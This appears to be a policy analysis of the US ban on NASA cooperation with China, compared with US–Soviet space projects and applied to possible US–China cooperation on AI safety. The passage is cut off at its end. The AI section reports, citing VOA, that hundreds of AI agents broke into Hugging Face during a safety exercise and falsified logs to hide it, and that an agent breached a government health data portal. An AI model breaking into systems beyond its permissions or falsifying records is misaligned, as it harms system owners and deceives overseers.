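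The rule was therefore still a proposal in early December 2026, and the block on it was about to expire. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), dated 3 December, reports that the budget office was preparing for another temporary funding law, to last until 31 March. It was unclear whether that law would renew the block. The campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science* warned that none of the pending funding bills renewed it. Representative Rosa DeLauro, who was in line to lead the House's spending committee from January, had insisted that any final deal must do so (Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026)).

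Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reports that more than 100 organizations complained to Congress in November that agencies, including NASA, were adopting parts of the rule in their own grant policies even though it had been blocked. The budget office had received at least 164,000 comments, many of them critical. Much of the opposition concerned other provisions, such as giving political appointees more say over grants, so neither the comments nor the votes in Congress show whether people oppose limiting work with China.

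### Did the ban lead China to build its own station?

The dates don't support the claim, made in many accounts, that the Wolf Amendment led China to build its own space station. Space Daily's *China was effectively shut out of the International Space Station* (2026) makes this claim in its headline: the United States passed the amendment in 2011, "so it [China] built its own".

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
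| September 1992 | China's leaders approve a crewed space programme in three stages, the last of them a space station |
| October 2003 | The first Chinese astronaut reaches orbit |
| September 2010 | China's leaders approve the plan for building the station |
| April 2011 | The Wolf Amendment becomes law |
| September 2011 | China launches Tiangong-1, a small test laboratory |
| April 2021 | China launches the station's first large module |
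| Late 2022 | China completes the station's basic structure |

China had been aiming to build a space station for almost 19 years when Congress passed the ban, and had approved the construction plan seven months earlier. It had set that goal before Russia was invited to join the International Space Station in 1993. Tiangong-1 launched five months after the ban, far too soon for the ban to have prompted it.

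The ban more plausibly reinforced China's existing plan to build a space station. The United States had turned China away from the International Space Station in the early 2000s, and the ban made it clear that the refusal would last. This probably helped Chinese officials who wanted an independent station, and it removed any reason to slow down in the hope of an invitation. But China had planned its own station since 1992, partly for prestige, and might well have built one even if it had been a partner in the ISS.

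### Did the ban work?

If Wolf's aim was to stop China from catching up, the record since 2011 is discouraging. Besides completing its space station, China put a rover on Mars in May 2021. In June 2024, Chang'e-6 brought back the first samples from the far side of the Moon. China plans to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030.

These achievements prove that China could do without NASA. Nobody can observe how much faster it would have gone with NASA's help, and any estimate depends on the kind of cooperation one imagines. More agreements like the one on measurements of the Earth would have sped up China's lunar programme very little. The talks on human spaceflight that Obama and Hu had agreed to might have led to something like Shuttle–Mir, with Chinese engineers learning how NASA runs long missions. That could have saved China several years, but it could also have made China dependent on a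 partner for parts that it instead learned to make.

I suspect the ban's effect was nearer the low end, because the older export rules would have stayed in place. Without the ban, NASA could have proposed a joint crewed mission, but it would have needed export licences for almost everything essential to the mission, and a suspicious Congress would still have controlled the funding.

If the committee is right that hundreds of forbidden collaborations took place, the ban's supporters can't claim that it kept NASA-funded know-how away from Chinese laboratories. But China's progress wouldn't prove the critics' case that such a ban fails, since by the committee's account nobody has properly enforced this one.

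Wolf's foreword to the committee's report, written 15 years after the ban, still cites human rights abuses and technology theft as the reasons for it. By his own account, then, the ban has not changed China's conduct. He might fairly answer, like earlier supporters of linkage, that he meant it as a protest, and it works as one for as long as it is in force.

The amendment's harms are easier to see, though small by the standards of national policy. American scientists who depend on grants waited three years for permission even to apply for Chang'e-5 samples. NASA lost direct access to Chinese ground stations in 2011. The harm from self-censorship is again impossible to measure.

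### Keep, repeal or amend

Supporters of the ban can cite the committee's argument that China's civilian, commercial and military space programmes are too closely integrated for NASA to know where its knowledge ends up. They can also point to a lack of reciprocity, since China has restricted foreign access to its largest database of academic papers while its own scientists read American journals freely. Some Chinese scientists also talk about space in terms that would worry rivals. Ye Peijian, a leading figure in China's lunar programme, has compared the Moon and Mars to disputed islands in the seas off China and said that later generations would blame those who could have gone and did not.

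The better argument for keeping the ban is that it does little harm. Multilateral work remains legal, and the exception has let through the exchanges that mattered most for safety. A default of "no" also guards against an agency's natural enthusiasm for its own projects. Cooperation is also hard to withdraw once it becomes dependence, as Congress found when the United States needed seats on Russian spacecraft. The Washington Examiner's *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* concludes that Congress should strengthen the law.

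Chinese officials want the Wolf Amendment removed. Bian Zhigang, deputy head of the Chinese space agency, called it the root of the obstacle to cooperation in June 2024, just after Chang'e-6 returned, and said the United States should remove it if it truly wanted regular exchanges. Wu Weiren, the chief designer of China's lunar programme, has argued that cooperation benefits both sides. He said in 2019 that American scientists had asked China to operate its relay satellite behind the Moon for longer so that a future American mission could use it.

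Bian overstates the ban's importance, because the two agencies did little together before 2011 and many other rules also restrict cooperation. But Americans still have a good argument for repeal that doesn't depend on trusting him. As in exchanges with the Soviet Union, the more open country has less to give away. The ban also can't isolate China. French, Italian and European Space Agency instruments flew on Chang'e-6, so China still gained partners and prestige, while American scientists missed the chance. If a project would reveal something sensitive, export controls could still stop it.

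But repeal would remove a protection that export rules only partly replace. Those rules control equipment and technical data fairly well but do much less about know-how that passes between colleagues in basic research. The Arizona State case also shows that universities can't always tell Washington whom their researchers work for.

Congress could address this by amending the ban to judge partners and subjects instead of counting countries. The current rule lets NASA fund a paper with a Chinese weapons laboratory if a third country takes part, but not a paper on tides involving only the United States and China. The committee wants to bar federally funded work with any entity on an American restricted list, however many countries take part, and Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks introduced a bill to do so on the day the report came out. Congress could pair that bill with standing permission for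 rescue planning, collision data and sample loans, so that discussing a stranded crew would not require a 30-day wait.

This option seems the best supported, though the evidence is modest. No harm has come to light from the contacts NASA certified, but they were few, and officials chose them because they were safe. Lists of restricted institutions also have gaps, and a laboratory can get around them by changing its name. The option also depends on China using the openings it is given. China's warning to NASA in October 2025 is a small sign that it might, since Americans had sent it such warnings for years before it sent one.

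## Which conditions explain why the Soviet Union became a partner and China did not

Supporters and opponents of the Wolf Amendment both cite US cooperation with the Soviet Union in space, but they disagree about what made it possible. NASA spent five years preparing to dock with a Soviet spacecraft while the Soviet Union aimed nuclear missiles at the United States, yet it may not spend money planning such a flight with China. The Diplomat (2021) describes China as the "odd one out" after four decades of international cooperation in space.

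Five of the six cases compared below involved Moscow. The sixth is NASA's dealings with China since 2011, which have produced some exchanges of data and samples but no joint project.

### Six cases, six conditions

Each condition needs a scoring rule, so that a reader who disagrees with a score can say why.

- A narrow interface: "yes" if each side could do its part from an agreed specification and joint tests, "partly" if one side also bought important parts from the other or lived aboard its station for months, and "no" if one side's hardware could not run without the other's.
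- Little military value in what crosses: "yes" if a weapons engineer would learn almost nothing beyond what journals already print, "partly" if the benefit was indirect, such as management skill or money for a rocket industry, and "no" if it would directly improve a weapon.
- Something useful for each side: "yes" if both could expect a practical benefit that neither could get as cheaply alone, and "partly" if the benefit was small or mainly symbolic.
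- The partners' relative standing: who was ahead in the relevant part of spaceflight, and which way the gap was moving.
- Support from national leaders: "yes" if presidents or prime ministers publicly committed themselves to the project, "partly" if they or their foreign ministers endorsed only talks or studies, and "no" if they left it to their agencies.
- Who could veto: the part of the American government most likely to stop the project. Congress can refuse money for anything NASA does, so it appears only where it used that power.

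| Case | Narrow interface | Little military value | Useful to each side | Relative standing | Leaders' support | Who could veto | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo–Soyuz | Yes | Partly | Partly | US ahead, Moon race over | Yes | President | Flew in 1975 |
| Shuttle–Salyut | Yes | Partly | Yes | Each ahead in one field | Partly | White House, after agency review | Shelved in 1978 |
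| COSPAS–SARSAT | Yes | Yes | Yes | About equal | No | President | In service from 1982 |
| Shuttle–Mir | Partly | Partly | Yes | US richer, Russia ahead in long stays | Yes | President | Flew in the 1990s |
| International Space Station | No | Partly | Yes | US ahead, Russia in decline | Yes | President, and Congress from 2000 | Still in orbit |
| NASA with China | Yes | Yes | Partly | US ahead, China gaining | Partly | Congress, by default | No joint project |

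Some of these scores are debatable. A critic of Apollo–Soyuz could change its "partly" on military value to "no", because running a space mission takes some of the same skills as running a missile programme. Someone who thinks the flight made war less likely would say it was fully useful to both sides.

A narrow interface, low military value and practical benefit each fail to distinguish the successes from the failures. The contacts with China had a narrow interface, and Shuttle–Salyut would have had one, but both failed. The space station lacks one and has survived a war in Europe. The contacts with China also had as little military value as the rescue satellites, which succeeded. Shuttle–Salyut failed despite promising more practical benefit than Apollo–Soyuz, which succeeded.

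The link between leaders' support and whether a project went ahead is clearest for the crewed projects. All three that flew had that support, while Shuttle–Salyut, which never flew, did not. Obama and Hu endorsed talks on human spaceflight in 2009 but never committed to a project. The rescue satellites went ahead without a president's backing, probably because they were useful and attracted little attention, so nobody had to take a political risk to defend them.

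This pattern could easily be luck. Without the rescue satellites, five cases remain, of which three succeeded. A condition unrelated to success but present in three of the five cases would have a one in ten chance of matching all five outcomes. With six such independent conditions, the chance that at least one would match is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%. The scores are also less objective than they look, because anyone who assigns them already knows how each case ended.

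The cases also influenced one another. Shuttle–Mir, which was part of the deal that brought Russia into the space station, used a descendant of the Apollo–Soyuz docking system. Several conditions also changed together. In 1972 the Moon race was over, relations were improving, and Nixon wanted something to announce at a summit. In 1993 Russia was poor and friendly, and Clinton wanted to keep its rocket engineers in Russia. Even if each condition were only yes or no, six conditions could combine in 64 ways, and there are only six cases. A single counterexample can still rule out the claim that one condition is enough, but the comparison is much weaker as proof of any fuller explanation.

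### The greater threat was the partner

The size of the military threat can't explain the difference by itself. The Soviet Union of 1975 was a far greater danger to the United States than China was in 2011. The joint flight went ahead even though, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Soviet Union in the mid-1970s began a second phase of anti-satellite weapons tests and developed nuclear-powered radar satellites to watch the oceans.

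Defenders of the ban reply that China is a different kind of adversary. In Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*, Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, debating Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council, argued that Cold War comparisons are irrelevant because China does not value transparency as the Soviets did. This is hard to reconcile with the Apollo–Soyuz talks, in which Soviet planners initially concealed their backup spacecraft and delivered agreed data late. Cheng also said that China's military is intertwined with its space programme, including research at prominent universities, but the same was true of the Soviet programme.

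Cheng's point about cyberattacks is stronger. A Soviet engineer who visited Houston in 1973 could take home what he remembered or had written down. An American who takes a laptop to Beijing could have everything on it stolen, and perhaps give an intruder a way into NASA's network. Travelling with an empty computer would reduce the risk, but engineers on a joint project would still have to exchange files for years. Cyberattacks therefore make a joint project riskier now than in 1975, whichever country is the partner.

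### An interface that was narrow and even

In principle, a docking flight with China would have started with more compatible hardware than Apollo–Soyuz did, because the Shuttle and China's first docking craft both used mechanisms descended from the 1975 design. Engineers would still have needed years of joint testing, and the Shuttle retired before China had docked anything. But the lack of a workable interface was not the reason a joint flight was ruled out.

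Jenks (2021), in *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace*, argues from Soviet memoirs and archives that the interface also had to put the two sides on equal terms. Early in the talks, the negotiators considered linking a Soviet craft with Skylab, the American station then in preparation. The Soviets rejected the idea because it would have given them a supporting role in an American mission. They would also have had to redesign much of their own system and reveal sensitive details, without being sure that the Americans would do the same.

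The question of equal treatment came up again in April 1972, when the Soviets withdrew their Salyut station from the joint flight and offered a Soyuz. They said a second docking port for Salyut would be too expensive and difficult. According to a timeline published by NASA, Low thought this reason was probably correct, but he also suspected that the Soviets did not want to commit a station when no Skylab would be available for a Soviet craft to visit later.

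One Soviet dispute over parity had nothing to do with security. The Soviets built a hotel for NASA's observers beside their mission control and filled it with good imported furniture. The KGB and the Foreign Ministry then pointed out that these arrangements were far better than those NASA had made for Soviet observers in Houston, which broke an order to observe parity. The Soviets closed the hotel to the Americans and gave them Soviet-made chairs and couches instead. This made the guests less comfortable, and the Soviets gained only a smaller difference between the two countries' arrangements.

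Equal treatment also caused political problems in the United States. When Caldwell Johnson accepted the Soviet preference for three guides on the docking ring instead of four, some of his American colleagues swore at him for giving in. Jenks describes the flight as a technological fix, an attempt to solve a political problem by engineering, and concludes that it failed because the design could not change how Americans thought about the Cold War. Part of his evidence is a lewd parody in the December 1975 *Playboy* that compared the docking to a grain sale many Americans considered a giveaway to Moscow. A magazine joke is weak evidence of public opinion, but the fate of Shuttle–Salyut supports his broader point. The White House lost interest in it even though engineers had already shown that such a docking could work.

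### The American lead after the Moon landing

Another explanation is that the United States had less to lose by sharing a flight once it had won the Moon race. Jenks thinks the Soviets also needed a success of their own before they could cooperate on even terms. He points out that the first detailed docking talks, in October 1970, came just after a successful robotic Luna mission to the Moon. That success may have made the Soviet engineers more confident, but it can't explain why their government agreed to the project, because the government had already accepted the American proposal in May.

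A large American lead was not enough to make a rival into a partner. The lead over China in 2011 was larger than the lead over the Soviet Union in 1970, yet only the Soviet Union became a partner. When the Wolf Amendment passed in 2011, China had not yet docked two spacecraft. By 1970 the Soviets had docked two with crews aboard, and they would soon put a station in orbit.

Whether the rival was falling behind or catching up explains the difference better than the size of the gap. Russia was falling behind in 1993. In Axios' *The U.S.-Russia collaboration in space is fraying* (2021), space policy specialist Bleddyn Bowen said the closeness of the 1990s would not return, because Russia had then been "broke" and "desperate". NASA's budget had also shrunk, which RANE's *Competing for Partners in Outer Space* (2016) cites as a reason the agency looked for partners. NASA's share of the federal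 budget fell from 4.2% at the height of Apollo to under 0.5% by 2016. China, however, was catching up in 2011, as Wolf complained, and could pay for its own station.

This account doesn't explain why Shuttle–Salyut failed, since neither history of that project attributes the failure to Soviet gains in space. But it does suggest that China now has more in common with the Soviet Union of 1963 than with that of 1975. Secure World Foundation's *Engaging with China on Space Activities* reports that China is considering sites for its planned Moon landings close to those of Artemis, the American programme to return there. No two rivals in the six cases started a joint crewed project while racing each other to the same destination. A landing would bring less prestige this time, because Americans first landed on the Moon in 1969, but the two governments would still have to share that prestige in a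 joint project.

The Space Review's *Tame the wolf, release the panda* draws the opposite lesson from prestige, arguing that China's space programme seeks status rather than global domination, so a joint project could satisfy that wish and improve relations. China may well value the recognition, but the United States would have to grant it by treating China as an equal. That was easier with the Soviet Union, which had just lost the race to the Moon, than it would be with China, which might win the current race.

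### A record of taking technology

China's record of acquiring American technology also doesn't explain the difference, because the Soviet Union had one too. The Office of Technology Assessment had no doubt that the Soviets were running an aggressive campaign to obtain Western technology and know-how, particularly for space. American officials knew of Soviet interest while preparing Apollo–Soyuz, but the two countries went ahead with the project. After a 1972 meeting of the joint working group on space medicine, a CIA bulletin discussed Soviet interest in NASA's space suits, according to the National Security Archive.

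The main difference was timing. The scandal over American help investigating Chinese rocket failures came before NASA had any substantial project with China, and it led to a report, company fines and stricter export laws. Members of Congress who opposed a Chinese project could therefore cite a specific case of harm, whereas opponents of Apollo–Soyuz could only predict harm, and nobody could check their prediction until after the flight.

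Secure World Foundation says the American companies' information made Chinese rockets and missiles more reliable, while the U.S. government found only that it may have. The foundation also argues that the export rules adopted in response didn't slow China, and that American satellite makers lost much of their foreign market because of them.

The foundation also describes a much older case, in which the United States transferred know-how by driving away an expert. Qian Xuesen worked on space projects at the California Institute of Technology until officials suspected him, wrongly in the foundation's view, of passing secrets to communists. They revoked his clearance and held him under house arrest for five years. He then moved to China and helped found its nuclear weapons and space programmes. His case shows that keeping a rival's scientists out can also transfer know-how, though it doesn't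 show that joint projects are safe.

### Presidents and a committee chairman

Nixon gave Apollo–Soyuz unusually visible support. He signed the agreement himself in Moscow, and Ezell and Ezell report that Vice President Spiro Agnew introduced NASA's administrator to the press in Washington the same afternoon. Clinton made the space station part of a wider bargain with Russia and had his vice president announce it. After such public commitments, dropping either project would have embarrassed the president who had backed it. Shuttle–Salyut began with an agreement between two agencies, so Carter could let it lapse quietly.

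Presidential support for working with China was brief. Obama followed his 2009 statement with two sets of bilateral exchanges, one on space safety and the other on security. Secure World Foundation reports that the first Trump administration tried to continue them but never held a formal meeting, and that the Biden administration did not continue them. The Wolf Amendment did not stop the State Department from holding such talks, so their collapse is the best evidence that cooperation lacked a sponsor even where the law allowed it. The ban may still have contributed, because diplomats had less reason to discuss projects that NASA could not carry out.

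Frank Wolf was able to start the ban because he chaired the subcommittee that wrote NASA's funding bill. He could add a clause to legislation the government needed to stay open, so the ban did not need a separate vote, and Obama could not veto it without also vetoing the funding. A different chairman might well have done no more than ask Bolden some hostile questions.

But one chairman's influence can't explain why the ban has lasted. The host of Secure World Foundation's discussion *10 Years of the Wolf Amendment* noted that Wolf has left Congress and that Congress has reaffirmed the policy every year. Payload reports that the leaders of the space committees in both chambers have supported it. The restrictions have also grown. According to Secure World Foundation, they now cover the National Space Council, which coordinates space policy for the White House, and require the FBI to certify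 that an activity will not pass sensitive technical information to China.

A ban that is already in the funding law is also easier to keep than to remove. Hart complained that even a small project now needs a major change of policy, whereas officials could once have started with something modest and built on it. An agency that wants to exchange data has to persuade the FBI and notify Congress, while opponents of the exchange don't have to do anything.

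Wolf started the ban, but it has probably lasted because few Americans lose much by it. No American astronaut depends on China to reach orbit, and the scientists who want Chinese lunar samples are a much smaller group than the companies and communities that depend on the station. Congress has relaxed such a rule when keeping it hurt Americans, as it did in 2005 so that NASA could buy Soyuz seats.

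### Relative gains or domestic politics?

Space rivals can agree to limit weapons in space with little goodwill, because they share the same orbits. James Clay Moltz's *The Politics of Space Security* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union gradually accepted limits on the weapons they could deploy there. In return, each got safe access for its own satellites, including those that watched for missile launches and forecast the weather. This restraint survived periods of severe hostility.

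Moltz's account fits the collision warnings and orbital data that American and Chinese operators have exchanged, since a crash would threaten both countries' satellites. Wider limits have been harder to agree on. Secure World Foundation reports that China and Russia have promoted a treaty against placing weapons in space for nearly two decades, while the United States has preferred voluntary rules of behaviour. Moltz's account does not fully explain joint missions, because a country can refuse one without putting its own satellites at risk.

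Relative gains and domestic politics are the two main candidate explanations, and they lead to different predictions about harmless projects. A government worried about what its rival gains should refuse to help with rockets but allow an exchange of data on movements of the Earth's crust. This prediction follows most clearly from Powell's version of relative-gains theory. A legislature that wants to condemn the rival, or to control its own president, has reason to stop the data exchange as well as the help with rockets.

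Concern about relative gains explains fairly well which joint projects with Moscow survived the early 1980s, since those that continued carried little risk. It doesn't explain the end of the space agreement, which the United States let lapse in protest over Poland.

The Wolf Amendment fits the domestic politics explanation better than the relative gains one. It led NASA to suspend its exchange of Earth measurements in 2011, and it still applies even to a paper on tides. The later exception for certified contacts sorts projects partly by risk, as relative gains would predict, but also includes a human rights test. Human rights were also one of the disputes surrounding the shelving of Shuttle–Salyut, the other failure in the table.

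In an undergraduate thesis, Melamed (2020) summarizes research in which the United States and each possible partner weigh every opportunity as it arises, comparing their respective gains with the status quo and taking their rivalry into account. This reasonably describes how American officials treated Soviet proposals, which they reviewed one at a time, but not a ban that applies before anyone has drafted a proposal.

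Ronci (2019), who studied hearings, letters and legal documents, describes the ban as a small part of the space relationship, but one that still significantly influences how the two programmes deal with each other. That seems right, because the ban turned a general suspicion of China into a rule that officials must follow even when a project carries no risk.

Domestic politics can't explain everything, since Congress had the same power over NASA's budget in 1975 and let Apollo–Soyuz fly. Relative gains help explain why China was the target. It was gaining on the United States, and the Cox Report had already persuaded many members of Congress that American know-how had helped it do so. Most plausibly, fear of China's gains made a restriction popular, while Wolf's position and the lack of a committed president determined when it came and how much it covered. The evidence for the second part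 is stronger, because the timing and wording of the ban are on record. Nobody can measure how much weight Congress put on China's gains, and members who wanted to protest about human rights had good reason to cite national security as well.

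## Whether those conditions could hold for frontier AI

Apollo and Soyuz had to fit together, and the docking ring naturally limited what the engineers needed to tell each other. American and Chinese companies can train, sell and replace AI models without telling each other anything, so the two countries' AI programmes would have a narrow interface only if their governments negotiated one.

A leak could also do more damage. A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, and a rival who copied a leading model's weights would have the model. The rival would need powerful computers to run it, but none of the skill that went into training it, so Kraft's reassurance that Apollo's know-how took years to acquire would not apply.

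Methods are closer to the know-how of the space programmes, but some are very easy to pass on. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which significantly improved its performance on many tasks. The Russian engineers who worked on the space station could not take an American rocket home, but two rivals that trained a model together would each have the whole capability afterwards.

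### What could take the place of the docking ring

The simplest candidate is a common format for reporting incidents. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be to require a report, and who receives which information. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, starts breaking into hospital computers abroad. A useful warning to the other country would list the systems the agent is attacking, when it started and how to block it. The recipient could act on this without knowing how the developer trained the model, just as a rescue service could use a position from COSPAS–SARSAT without knowing how the satellite worked.

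Sharing incident reports would become risky once the recipient asked why the safeguards had failed. After the Intelsat crash, Western engineers could pass on know-how to China's rocket builders by asking good questions. A joint review of an AI failure could transfer know-how in both directions, because the developer would have to describe how it monitors its models and the visiting reviewers would reveal through their questions what they check at home. Incident reports therefore keep the exchange narrow only if they stop at the warning. That limit may be hard to keep, since safety concerns repeatedly led the Apollo–Soyuz engineers to examine other parts of each other's spacecraft.

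Governments could also agree on safety protocols, which are written procedures for developing and testing models. Several leading developers have published frameworks for handling serious risks, and leading Chinese developers have signed voluntary commitments issued by a think tank under China's industry ministry. The United States and China could therefore compare existing texts, which would reveal little that isn't already public.

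Even the protection of model weights might fit this pattern. Companies have to keep their security measures secret, but Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could work on common standards, including interface specifications for the hardware that protects the weights. The talks would be awkward because each side probably worries most about theft by the other.

Verification tools, which check that a party is doing what it promised, could do much more than reports or protocols, but they are much less developed. Such a tool might confirm how much computing power a company used to train a model, or whether it used a particular dataset. It would only confirm or refute a claim the company had already made, whereas an open-ended inspection could reveal much more. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed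 resolution, so everyone knew in advance how much the others could see.

AI has no equivalent of those sensors yet. By the paper's own account, methods for verifying how computing hardware is used are at an early stage, and methods for proving mathematically that a language model meets a specification are severely underdeveloped. American and Soviet engineers could compare working docking designs by the end of 1971, whereas their counterparts in AI verification would still have to do much of the basic research.

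### Which safety research could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues list four risks that a country runs when it works with a rival on the technical side of AI safety:

- The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
- The rival could gain more strategic capability from it than its partner does.
- It could expose secrets outside AI, such as details of the computer networks that a model might attack.
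- The rival could abuse its access, for example by planting a hidden flaw in a shared tool.

They then consider how far each risk applies to four kinds of research.

| Research | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely for most tools | Avoidable if the tool checks only what both already know | A real concern, for instance about chips and data centres | Possible through hidden flaws, which open development might reveal |
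| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable | Only by tilting the standards |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and software | Possible | Less likely, since both sides have access | Possible | Yes, by misuse or tampering |
| Evaluations of models | Only indirectly | Yes, if testers share ways to draw out a model's full ability | Yes for subjects such as cyberattacks | Depends on access to the models |

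The paper concludes that verification and protocols are the less difficult areas. Its case is convincing for protocols, which mostly record what all the parties already know, but weaker for verification. Engineers designing a hardware check might need detailed knowledge of each other's chips, and an inspector counting processors could also see a data centre's security measures. The paper favours verification partly because states are more likely to trust a tool they helped to develop. That is a good reason to accept some risk, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

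*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary published about three months earlier by RAND, an American research organization, is more cautious. It advises that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. Joint research on verification is technical, so this advice would count against it. The two works agree on protocols and incident reports, which makes these the best-supported candidates for a narrow interface.

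Bucknall and colleagues also mention a shared international computing cluster for safety research, which they compare with the International Space Station. Russia was poor and friendly when it joined the station, and NASA had to learn a good deal about its suppliers. China is not poor, and Washington does not consider it friendly, so the station is weak evidence on whether such a cluster could work.

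### The nuclear locks

Sharing safety technology with a rival has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. According to Bucknall and colleagues, both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without compromising weapons secrets.

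In the same years, Moscow ignored or refused most American offers of joint spaceflight. The locks avoided several of the problems that had blocked those offers. Neither country had to share prestige, and the Americans did not need the Soviets to open a factory or deliver anything in return. The United States benefited because Soviet weapons became less likely to go off by mistake.

Grieco's formula shows why such a lock is an easy case. Suppose sharing a safety device is worth 5 to each country because it makes an accident less likely, but also adds c to the rival's strength. Sharing is then worth 5 − kc to the country that gives the device away, where k is higher for more suspicious governments. For a simple lock, c is close to zero, so even a very suspicious government, with k at 3, keeps nearly the full 5. The same government would refuse to share an AI safety technique also worth 5 if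 c were more than about 1.7. These numbers are invented, but the argument over sharing AI safety techniques is largely about the size of c.

RAND gives several reasons to think it is often large. Developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to behave well, and the same method could teach it Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also help train it to do so. Research into the inner workings of models has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers who, like many in China, can't buy enough advanced chips.

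The owner of a safer system may also take more risks with it. RAND reports that American policymakers withheld the nuclear locks from Pakistan partly because they feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness. China might be more willing to put an AI model in a weapon if American research had made the model more reliable. The locks are therefore a good precedent for sharing warnings and procedures, where c is small, but a poor one for sharing techniques that make a model work better.

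RAND thinks that earlier contact between American and Soviet experts helped the United States share the locks with the Soviet Union. The lack of such contact hindered sharing them with China. American and Chinese scientists later cooperated on nuclear power and civil nuclear safety. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that this followed the political opening of the early 1970s, when the United States led in every part of the field and China was a latecomer eager to learn. Unlike in AI today, the two countries were not yet close competitors.

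### A hazard for both countries

Crew rescue gave Apollo–Soyuz a practical purpose that either government could defend. The 2026 incidents with AI agents may give US–Chinese contact over AI a similar purpose. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the American government's overseas broadcaster VOA, cites two. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Agents capable of such breaches could also break into the systems of Chinese companies or ministries.

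Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that unauthorized access by an autonomous agent would be a likely reason for one country to notify the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Such warnings might benefit one country more than the other. Both of VOA's examples involve an American company's agents, so the United States would have had more to report. If China had similar incidents and kept quiet about them, the channel would resemble the communications experiment of the 1960s, in which the Soviet side received signals but declined to send any. But a project can survive uneven benefits. The Soviet Union stayed in COSPAS–SARSAT even though none of the people rescued in its early years were Soviet. The United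 States could also learn from China's experience, since RAND noted in early 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting.

An AI incident, unlike a stranded crew, could also be mistaken for an attack. A break-in by an American company's AI agents, for example, could look very much like a cyberattack by the US government. A prompt warning that the break-in was an accident might stop the victim from retaliating, but a government that had ordered an attack would also have reason to call it an accident. A warning will be more believable if it includes something the recipient can check and use, such as a way to shut the agents out.

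A shared hazard encourages cooperation only if both governments believe in it. When American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to four people who attended. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the mood changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, alarmed officials in both capitals.

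### An unfinished race

The race with China is the hardest obstacle to overcome. Apollo–Soyuz came after the Moon race was over. In AI, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said at a panel reported by VOA, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. AI also has no agreed finish line like the first Moon landing, so governments that wait for the race to end before they cooperate may wait indefinitely.

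Some people reply that if Chinese researchers will discover a technique within a few months anyway, the United States gives up only those months by sharing it. Holdren made the same argument about rockets in 2011. RAND agrees that Chinese researchers will probably find most of the same secrets, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster.

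The short-lead argument also leaves out the effect of a close race on k, the weight that a government puts on the gap in gains. When one side is far ahead, it may care little if its rival gains a little more from a deal. With V at 5, a gap of 4 and k at 0.5, the deal is worth 5 − 2 = 3. In a close race the secrets may be worth less, so the gap might be only 1, but if either side could still win, k could be 6. The deal is then worth 5 − 6 = −1. These figures are again made up, and others could give the opposite result. Still, they show that a short lead can make a government less willing to share even though it has less to give away.

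Another problem is that an agreement describing how a particular AI model works would be out of date long before anyone had tested it. Apollo–Soyuz flew in July 1975, just over five years after the Soviets accepted a common docking mechanism in May 1970. AI companies now replace their leading models within months. If a company did so every six months, ten generations would pass in those five years.

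This is a further reason to prefer incident reports, which describe what an agent does to other people's computers. The docking ring is encouraging because it connected parts of a spacecraft that designers had no need to change. The design remained in use after Apollo was retired, with later versions used on the Shuttle and two space stations. An agreed list of what a warning must contain could likewise outlast many models. Verification tools would become obsolete sooner if they depended on the details of particular chips or training methods.

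### The dialogue of 2026

National leaders currently support at least talks on AI, whereas Shuttle–Salyut lacked such support. That support took several years to produce anything. American and Chinese leaders first discussed the dangers of AI near San Francisco in 2023. The disappointing talks in Switzerland followed in May 2024. That November, the two presidents agreed in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue but that the team had not seemed very interested.

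After Mythos appeared, officials discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious of American motives, saying Washington wanted AI on the agenda of the next summit because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Sullivan, who had met the same suspicion in office, said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

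In September, US and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the exchanges, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington, and their governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

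The two governments agreed on the substance but described some of it differently. The September entries below come from the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

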